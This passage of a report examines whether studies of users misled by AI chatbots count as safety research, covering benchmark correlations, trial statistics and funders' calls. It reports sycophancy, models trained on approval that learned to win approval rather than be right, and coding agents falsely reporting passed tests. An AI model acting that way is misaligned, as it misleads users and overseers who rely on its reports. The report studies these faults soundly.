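where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If four models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 4th on capability and 1st, 2nd, 4th and 3rd on safety, ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 80%. Identical orders give 100% and opposite orders give −100%. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure is about as close to capability as another capability test would be. Ren and colleagues called anything under 40% low.

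| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Brier score | Calibration and accuracy together | 95.5% (with accuracy) |
| RMS calibration error | Calibration alone | 20.1% (with accuracy) |
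| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Higher scores mean safer behaviour throughout, so the last row shows that the more capable models were more sycophantic. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Ren and colleagues also found support for the third premise. Safety scores on a test of dangerous biological knowledge had a correlation of −87.5% with capability, so the more capable models knew more that could help someone make a weapon.

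The choice between the two calibration measures can change the result considerably. Suppose one model assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time, while another assigns 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so both have an RMS calibration error of zero. The Brier score adds a term for accuracy, which in this simple case is p(1 − p), where p is the share of right answers. The first model therefore scores 0.24 and the second 0.09, where lower is better. A developer using the Brier score could report better "calibration" after only making the model more accurate.

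### The limits of the correlations

A high correlation between models' capabilities and their scores on a safety benchmark doesn't prove that capability caused the safer behaviour. Companies that can afford to train larger models may also spend more on safety training, which would produce the same correlation. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is any good. A test that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero.

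The figures also depend on which models the researchers include. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared two safety tests for AI agents and found a strong negative correlation across seven models (−0.64), but almost none across 18 (+0.02). When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, which is more reliable than using seven, but developers have since replaced those models, so the sycophancy result needs checking on current ones.

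For the applicant, the biggest gap in Ren and colleagues' study is that no users took part. One of its 12 capability benchmarks was MedQA, the collection of exam questions that proved a poor guide in the Oxford experiment. Scores on another benchmark, QuALITY, track capability when models answer its questions alone. But when Michael and colleagues used the same stories to study debate, they measured whether a human judge reached the right answer, which a more capable model doesn't guarantee. Ren and colleagues are right that a higher model score on QuALITY wouldn't show better oversight, but their correlation can't show whether a method such as debate helps people.

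This also weakens the argument's first premise, because a model can make fewer errors while the remaining ones become harder to spot. The applicant can answer much of the objection by reporting the false approval rate separately, similar to how RMS calibration error measures calibration separately from accuracy, while the Brier score combines them.

Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on flaws that will remain in future models and give less attention to those that scaling will probably fix. This suggests asking of any fault whether it would shrink if the model became more able and nothing else changed. Errors such as a wrong daily limit for a painkiller would probably become less common, because a more able model is likely to give the right figure. Sycophancy didn't shrink in the models that Ren and colleagues examined, and Smyth and colleagues found that false reports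 by coding agents are still common among recent models. Whether users would misread correct answers less often is harder to predict, because a more able model might write more clearly or only at greater length.

The test is better for choosing research than for defining safety. A model that gives the right dose in two years does not help a patient who takes the wrong one this year. The condition that a model "only became more able" is also rarely met, because developers change a model's training as well as its size.

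### The reputation of alignment research

Christiano raised a different concern in 2022, in a post called "AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications". By alignment he means building AI systems that robustly advance human interests. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies use alignment techniques to make their products cautious and inoffensive.
2. If people hear that these products are alignment's great successes, those who find them frustrating will come to dislike alignment.
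3. That backlash would weaken support for preventing catastrophe.
4. Researchers should therefore keep alignment distinct from its use in current products.

The argument is about how to describe the work. Christiano accepts that researchers can develop alignment techniques on existing systems, and that this may help prevent worse failures later. He would have no reason to object to the applicant's experiment if she described it accurately.

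The applicant also isn't trying to make a chatbot inoffensive. A chatbot that refuses to discuss painkillers might leave a volunteer's false belief uncorrected, and the applicant's questions would reveal that. Her measure would therefore penalise some of the excessive caution that Christiano expects people to resent.

Excluding these harms carries a reputational risk, as including them does. If safety researchers dismiss harm to present-day users, people who work on that harm may become opponents rather than allies. Both predictions are guesses about how the public or other researchers will react, with little evidence behind them.

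Christiano has also pointed out that people may misjudge research if they mistake its purpose. He was studying ways to detect unusual behaviour inside a model, with future catastrophes in mind. Someone who thought the work was meant to prevent self-driving car crashes would find many of his technical choices strange. The applicant faces the same problem, so she needs to tell reviewers whether she wants to help today's patients or prepare future supervisors. To help patients, she should recruit people like them and compare the chatbot with a web search. To prepare supervisors, she should recruit people who are trying to catch errors and compare methods of checking.

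### What researchers think

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. In every discipline they analysed, respondents carried out studies with people less often than they thought such studies would be useful. Lack of time was the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of money.

Respondents also rated the risk from four problems, based on likelihood and severity. They rated both biased decisions and human extinction as high risk, and considered biased decisions a current problem. This suggests that many of these researchers regard some harms from people's use of AI as serious, not just as product defects. Compared with sociotechnical researchers, technical researchers placed less value on studies with people relative to methods such as automated benchmarks, and worked with other disciplines less often.

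The survey doesn't show what most safety researchers would fund. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference on safe and ethical AI, and people who like studies with human participants may have been more willing to answer. They didn't ask anyone to divide a budget between misled users and other problems. They also warn against "human-washing", in which researchers add a few participants to make a study look valid. An experiment on misled users would still need to be well designed to be good safety research.

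### Positions in between

A funder could support only some projects on misled users, including those on dishonesty and excluding those on ordinary error. A coding agent that "knows" its tests failed but reports success would count, while a chatbot that gives the wrong dose because it learned the wrong dose would not. This distinction has some appeal because learning more facts doesn't by itself make a model report them honestly, and the results from MASK are consistent with this. But it is difficult to determine what a model believes, and the funder would have to do so. The distinction would also exclude the convincing wrong answers that Wen and colleagues studied, if the model had no better answer to conceal. A chatbot that misleads users by telling them only selected truths might not be counted as dishonest either.

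Two other boundaries do not depend on belief. A funder could include faults that are likely to persist as models improve, or faults that are serious and hard for the user to notice. The table compares all three boundaries.

| Case | Dishonesty | Likely to persist | Serious and hard to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a wrong painkiller limit that it learned | No | Probably not | Yes |
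| A coding agent reports success when its internal estimate is that tests failed | Yes | Probably | Depends on the software |
| A chatbot agrees with a patient's plan to stop her blood pressure tablets, against its internal estimate | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| A user misreads a correct dose | No | Unclear | Yes |
| A chatbot gives the wrong year for the discovery of penicillin | No | Probably not | No |

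The persistence rule fits a funder that wants its research to remain useful, but it relies on forecasts that could be wrong and need revising with each generation of models. The rule about serious, unnoticed faults is closest to ordinary safety engineering. It would cover the wrong dose even if companies were likely to correct it within a year, so a funder with little money might combine the two rules.

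A funder could separate research on methods from the testing of products. Comparing five chatbots' answers about rashes would help people choose between them, but the results would go out of date when the companies released new versions. An experiment could remain useful for longer if it tested whether lay users catch more errors when a program shows them what it left out. An applicant could ask the safety funder to pay for the experiment and ask the companies, or a health agency, to pay for the comparison.

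## What funders and reviewers have decided

In February 2023, NSF offered $20 million for research on safe learning-enabled systems, in partnership with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million and filed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", although NSF's call also dealt with systems already used in medicine and finance. The partners could observe the review process, but NSF decided which proposals to fund, so an applicant's chances would have depended on how NSF's reviewers read the call.

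### What the 2023 call includes

NSF wanted developers to prevent "undesirable system behaviors", which it said included silent failures as well as crashes and wrong predictions. One of its examples was reporting unjustified confidence on inputs unlike the training data, as a chatbot would if it called a very rare rash "definitely" eczema. Chatbots can be just as overconfident about common rashes. The example doesn't cover those cases, but NSF offered it as an illustration, so a reviewer needn't treat it as a limit.

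NSF's other example was "competently achieving unintended objectives". That is roughly what happened in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where the models learned to win approval rather than to be right.

The call also lists "reliability under human error" among its notions of safety. The plainest reading is that a system should stay safe when a person makes a slip, such as forgetting to mention that a headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o's advice to rest in a dark room would fail that test. Believing a wrong answer is less clearly a human error in this sense, because the model made the first mistake. Leveson would say that the distinction hardly matters, since designers are responsible for the conditions in which people make errors, but a reviewer from another tradition might insist on it.

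NSF asked for "end-to-end" safety without specifying where a system ends. If a chatbot gives a correct dose and the user misreads it, that exposes a fault in the system only if the system extends past the chatbot's output to the user's decision. An applicant studying such misreadings would need to state openly that the system includes the user's decision and defend that choice, because most of the study depends on it.

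### What it excludes

NSF placed four kinds of proposal out of scope:

- those that apply existing machine learning methods without addressing safety characteristics such as robustness or uncertainty;
- those that study learning-enabled systems without also studying their safety;
- those that increase safety mainly by improving standard measures of performance, such as accuracy;
- those that aim to secure systems against adversaries.

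The exclusion of adversaries doesn't affect the applicant, since nobody is attacking her chatbot. The clause about performance is more likely to rule out her proposal, and people interested in AI safety disagreed online about what it meant. One reader thought it excluded research that would greatly raise AI capabilities. Another thought it excluded only work that makes a system safer by removing incompetence that standard metrics already measure. On that view, NSF could still fund a tool for understanding models even if it turned out to be more useful for building stronger ones.

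The wording favours the narrower reading. NSF excluded proposals that increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better performance, so a reviewer has to ask how a project makes a system safer, whatever else it produces. Suppose a team discovers how a model stores facts about drugs and uses this to flag doubtful doses. The project is in scope because the flags would work even if the model became no more accurate, although other developers might use the discovery to build more capable models. If the team instead trains the model on more pharmacology textbooks until it makes fewer errors, the project is out of scope, even though patients would benefit. People who want safety funding to avoid speeding up AI in general might object to the first project, but this clause gives their objection little support.

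The applicant can answer the clause by pointing to the false approval rate, which a model can't lower just by making fewer errors. She couldn't give that answer if she promised only to make a chatbot more accurate.

She could more easily overlook NSF's condition that proposals advance both the design of safe systems and the methods for reasoning about their safety. A study that only counts misled volunteers would not meet it, because it does not advance design. NSF also wanted results that apply beyond specific problem instances, so a comparison of five chatbots' answers about rashes would have done badly.

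### What the money went to

The first round funded 11 projects for $10.9 million, according to NSF. Five concern robots, vehicles, power systems or other autonomous machines. Two develop reinforcement learning with safety guarantees, and two deal with systems that encounter unfamiliar data or environments. The other two concern generative AI. Researchers at Harvard are looking for mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will behave as intended. A team from UCLA and the University of Illinois is writing algorithms to check systems that generate output in sequence, as language models do.

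NSF introduced these awards as a way to help AI advance "hand in hand with user safety", but none of the award summaries describes an experiment with users. The UCLA and Illinois project comes closest, because its aims include building public trust. Trust is a poor substitute for the applicant's measure, because a person can completely trust a chatbot that is misleading her. Another award in the program, CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, also concerns learning methods.

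These choices fit the program's origins. Federal News Network reported that it was meant to apply to software the safety principles engineers had learned from bridges and airplanes. But the list of winners doesn't show whether reviewers turned down studies of misled users or nobody proposed one.

Earlier spending is hard to classify for a different reason. *Trust Issues*, from the Federation of American Scientists, sorts a random sample of 500 awards from NSF's computing directorate from 2018 to 2022. It estimates that 10–15% of the directorate's AI money went to trustworthy AI, including about 6% to robustness and safety. The other categories of trustworthy AI were interpretability, fairness and privacy. There was no category for harm that arises through a person's use of a system, so the analysts might have filed a study of misled patients under applications of AI, or left it out as not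 being about AI at all. The estimate therefore can't show whether NSF was neglecting such studies.

### One proposal, six requirements

The call required every proposal to do six things, and the applicant could have done all of them. Suppose she wants to study an assistant that answers medical questions and writes short programs. Because NSF asked for design as well as measurement, she adds a checking tool. When the assistant gives a dose, the tool shows the matching line from the drug's official leaflet. When it writes a program, the tool reports how many records went in and how many the program used. Her proposal might then run as follows:

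1. She describes the learned component, which is the language model, and explains why it suits the system. People already ask such models for medical advice and for code, and no set of hand-written rules could answer such varied questions.
2. She states in plain English what safety means: people without training in a field, using the assistant and its checking tool, accept fewer than 5% of its wrong answers in that field. This is an empirical claim, and her experiment could show that it is false.
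3. She explains why this property is critical. If 10% of the assistant's answers are wrong and users accept 5% of those, they accept a wrong answer about once in 200 questions. If they accept 41%, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did before one of the models was trained on approval, they accept one about every 24 questions.
4. She lists her assumptions about the environment. Her users are adults who read English well, have no emergency and can take as long as they like. Nobody is tampering with the assistant, and its developer has not changed the model since the test.
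5. She provides a partly automated way to measure the property. Tests identify the wrong programs and pharmacists identify the wrong medical answers. Software then mixes these with right answers, shows them to volunteers and records what each person accepts.
6. She validates the method on a working assistant with real volunteers. NSF returned proposals for more than $800,000 without review if they didn't include an experiment on an actual system, so this part would also make her eligible for a larger grant.

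### Why 59 trials could be enough

Call it a trial when one volunteer judges one wrong answer. Suppose the applicant runs 59 independent trials and nobody accepts a wrong answer. If the true rate of acceptance were 5%, each volunteer would have a 95% chance of rejecting the answer, and the chance that all 59 did so would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

That is just under 5%, and it would be lower if the true rate were above 5%. A clean run of 59 would therefore be surprising unless the true rate were below 5%, which is what it means for the result to support her claim at 95% confidence. Fifty-eight trials would fall slightly short, because 0.95⁵⁸ is about 0.051.

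The calculation allows no acceptances. To allow one at the same confidence, she would need 93 trials, and she would have to choose that number in advance. If she planned 59 trials, saw one acceptance and then added 34 more, she would have two chances to pass, and the 95% confidence would no longer hold.

A plan for exactly 59 trials is also risky, even with an excellent tool. If users accepted only 1% of wrong answers, the chance of seeing no acceptances would be 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55%, so the applicant would fail to support a true claim nearly half the time. With 181 trials she could allow up to four acceptances, and the same tool would pass about 96% of the time. The extra 122 trials would probably be worth the money.

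The trials also have to be independent. Suppose she recruited only ten volunteers and gave each of them six wrong answers. Some people are more suspicious than others, so one person's six verdicts will tend to be similar. If the correlation between them were 0.2, the usual correction would be to divide the 60 trials by 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2, which is 2, making them equivalent to about 30 independent trials. If the volunteers accepted none of the wrong answers, she could then claim only that the acceptance rate is below about 10%.

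The wrong answers have to vary as well. If 59 people all reject the same absurd dose, the applicant learns very little about other errors. The simplest solution is to draw 59 volunteers and 59 wrong answers at random and pair them off. She would need to do this separately for medicine and programming, because a good result in one field could otherwise hide a bad result in the other.

### Where a reviewer could still object

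A volunteer who rejected every answer would get a perfect score on this test, and so would a checking tool that made people distrust every answer. The applicant therefore has to set a minimum acceptance rate for right answers too, such as 80%. Each volunteer could judge ten answers, only one of them wrong, which would also keep volunteers from assuming that every answer was wrong.

In its call, NSF criticised the usual practice of testing a system on a fixed set of examples, because this gives limited assurance when conditions change. It preferred test data generated systematically from operating conditions that are realistic but "appropriately pessimistic". The applicant's fifty-nine ordinary wrong answers could therefore draw the objection that they are the kind of fixed test set NSF wanted to move away from. She could respond by selecting the errors that earlier volunteers found most convincing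 and by giving some people a time limit. Her tool would then be less likely to pass, but a pass would be stronger evidence that it works.

A medical reviewer would probably ask about the answer key. If the pharmacists mark one correct answer as wrong, a volunteer who sensibly accepts it will spoil a run of 59. The applicant should have other experts recheck every answer marked wrong before the trials begin, because afterwards she would be tempted to recheck only the ones that hurt her result.

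Reviewers might also doubt that 5% is achievable. Wen and colleagues paid people to find mistakes, and those people missed far more than 5% of them even before the model was trained on approval. The applicant would need a pilot study showing that the checking tool makes a large difference. Without one, she could claim a less demanding figure, such as 20%, but she would then have to explain why a system that persuades people to accept one in five of its errors should be called safe.

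A control engineer could make the more basic objection that the claim is about how people behave and provides no guarantee about the model. The best reply is that NSF accepted empirical notions of safety as well as mathematical ones and listed human error among the things a safe system should withstand. This might not persuade someone who expected a proof. NSF let applicants suggest suitable reviewers and name people they would prefer not to have, so the applicant could have improved her chances, perhaps by suggesting a pharmacist and a psychologist who studies how people use software.

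Her result would also go out of date with the model, as with most tests of a commercial chatbot. That matters less if she presents the checking tool and the testing procedure as her contribution.

### What later calls name and leave out

The program's last deadline was in January 2024 and NSF has since archived it, so a researcher with this idea now has to seek funding elsewhere.

Among the later calls, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, comes closest to her subject. The funder wants to know when models reinforce "manipulative, misleading, or approval-seeking dynamics" with real users. It treats sycophancy in released products as a form of misalignment, meaning behaviour that doesn't match what people intended, and cites Wen and colleagues as evidence. It also asks when training leads a model to pursue a stand-in for the real goal, such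 as users' approval instead of helpfulness, and what evidence would show that a test predicts behaviour in settings such as healthcare.

These questions are mostly about what models learn. Research on chatbots that have learned to please their users would fit, but research on users who misread a dose the chatbot stated correctly probably wouldn't, because the model did what its developer intended. Schmidt Sciences also excludes product engineering meant for immediate use, policy research, and "epistemic integrity". That last exclusion seems to be aimed at tools that show where a picture or text came from, since the examples given are content authenticity and watermarking. Someone could still stretch the phrase to cover any research on false beliefs.

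The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, describes alignment research as the study of how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. Under this description, a user's false belief about a drug could count as a harmful side effect of training a chatbot to be agreeable. The institute received more than 800 applications, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60 projects. Total funding for its alignment program has reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

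In one funded project related to sycophancy, economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are modelling how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs this creates. The award shows that UK AISI will support research on systems that adapt to their users. It is weaker evidence that the institute would fund an experiment with patients, because this project uses economic theory. However, the institute also lists cognitive science among the fields it has funded, so the program is open to studies of how people think.

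The Frontier Model Forum lists 11 grants from the AI Safety Fund, including a Morgan State University project on how people perform in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools, and a "human uplift" study by a company called Nemesys Insights. Both titles suggest designs like the applicant's, in which one group of people has the AI and another doesn't. The fund is evidently willing to pay for human participants, but none of its calls named medical advice, which would still be a difficulty for the applicant. It chose the 11 from more than 100 proposals, and plans to spend its remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles in AI safety and security.

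The newest of these programs is aimed at military users. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs it with NSF and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and *AI Forge* (2026) sets out its research challenges. DARPA argues that national security needs AI research that private companies neglect because it has no immediate commercial payoff. Critics used the same reasoning to argue for leaving misled customers to the market, but DARPA applies it to soldiers and analysts, whom the market doesn't serve.

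Much of what DARPA wants to prevent would be familiar to the applicant. It warns that software that automatically explains an AI system could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and lead people to trust the system too much. It also wants models to recognise the limits of their competence and stop to ask a person for guidance when the stakes are high. An AI system advising a commander could fail as GPT-4o failed the Oxford participant with the headache. But DARPA wants to protect operators from over-trust, and NSF's *AI Forge* likewise describes the aim as AI that is "understandable to its operators".

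DARPA drew these challenges from a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, which helps to explain the emphasis. By contrast, nearly everyone at NSF's 2025 workshop came from a university. In late August 2026, the program's website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects, according to AI Forge. Each project will last up to a year and cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more, DARPA told potential applicants. A year is not long to build an answer key, recruit volunteers and test a remedy.

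The table gives a judgement of how the applicant's proposal would fare under each call, and how she could adapt it.

| Funder or program | Proposal as written | A version that would fit better |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences | Partly in scope | Compare a model before and after training on approval, to see whether the training caused the false beliefs |
| UK AISI | Unclear | Test which methods of oversight let untrained people catch a model's errors |
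| AI Safety Fund | Probably out of scope | Test whether AI tools mislead the people who defend computer networks |
| DARPA | Probably out of scope | Give trained operators wrong explanations of an AI system's decision and count how many they accept |

She could keep her basic method in every row, but who might be misled and what might mislead them would change. These funders seem more open to experiments with people than to patients and chatbots as a subject.

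### NSF after 2023

NSF has supported research on her subject outside the safety program. A grant database lists $349,875 from NSF for *A Safety-Aware Learning Framework for Identifying and Mitigating Risks in Human-LLM Interactions*, a healthcare project led by Chenguang Wang at the University of California, Santa Cruz. According to the abstract, the risks arise "not from the model alone, but from how people interact with it", which is very close to the definition of interaction harm. The examples include patients who rely too heavily on automated advice and patients whom a system unintentionally steers towards unsafe decisions. The abstract presents the expected methods as a contribution to AI safety.

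Wang's project will train models to detect risks such as overreliance and manipulation, then develop ways to reduce those risks while taking account of what the user wants and the clinical situation. The abstract describes testing these methods in digital simulations of addiction recovery and mental health support. There are good ethical reasons not to begin with vulnerable patients, but simulated patients were a poor guide to real people in the Oxford experiment. A method that protects simulated patients would therefore still need to be tested with real ones.

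The award shows that at least some NSF reviewers judged such work worth funding when its authors called it safety research. It doesn't show that the 2023 program would have accepted the work, because different reviewers would have applied different criteria.

NSF has also made it harder to fund research on a neighbouring subject, misinformation. In April 2025 it announced that it would not support research aimed at combating misinformation if the results could be used to infringe Americans' protected speech and promote a preferred view on matters of public debate. It ended existing misinformation grants as well. The applicant's study falls well outside that wording, because how often to take a painkiller and whether a program drops patients from a table are hardly matters of public debate. She would still be wise to use "errors" and "false beliefs" instead of "misinformation". A study of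 whether chatbots mislead people about vaccines would be in a weaker position, even if it used the same method.

An active NSF call that emphasizes anticipating threats in new technologies includes "human aspects" and "information ecosystems" among its five topics. It allows up to $1.2 million for a research project, which would easily pay for a study with a few hundred volunteers. But reviewers may ask what threat an applicant is studying, and a chatbot that gives a wrong dose by mistake doesn't look much like a threat.

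Granted AI's *NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a page on a commercial grants site, reports that in December 2025 NSF cut the minimum number of external reviews from three to two and made panel discussions optional. If so, a proposal that crosses fields has become riskier to submit. An engineer who dislikes experiments with volunteers could write one of the two reviews, and a psychologist might never get to respond.

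NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, listed safety and human-AI interaction under the same heading in its 2023 call for papers, along with fairness, interpretability and privacy. Researchers could therefore submit a study of misled users without deciding which of the two fields it belonged to, though they might not get a reviewer who knew how to judge an experiment with people.

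### A company reviewing its own model

Developers also act as reviewers when they decide whether to release a model. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users too much. The company wrote that May that its standard tests had looked good and that users in a trial had seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

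OpenAI had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thought this might have weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. Williams and colleagues had warned of something similar the year before, after experiments with simulated users. OpenAI's users were real, and it treated their preference for the flattering model as evidence that the model was ready.

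OpenAI then said it would now treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and problems with a model's personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could measure them only indirectly and trials with users looked good. This goes further than most of the funders' calls, because it makes faults that mislead ordinary users a reason to hold back a product. OpenAI itself still judges whether it keeps that promise.
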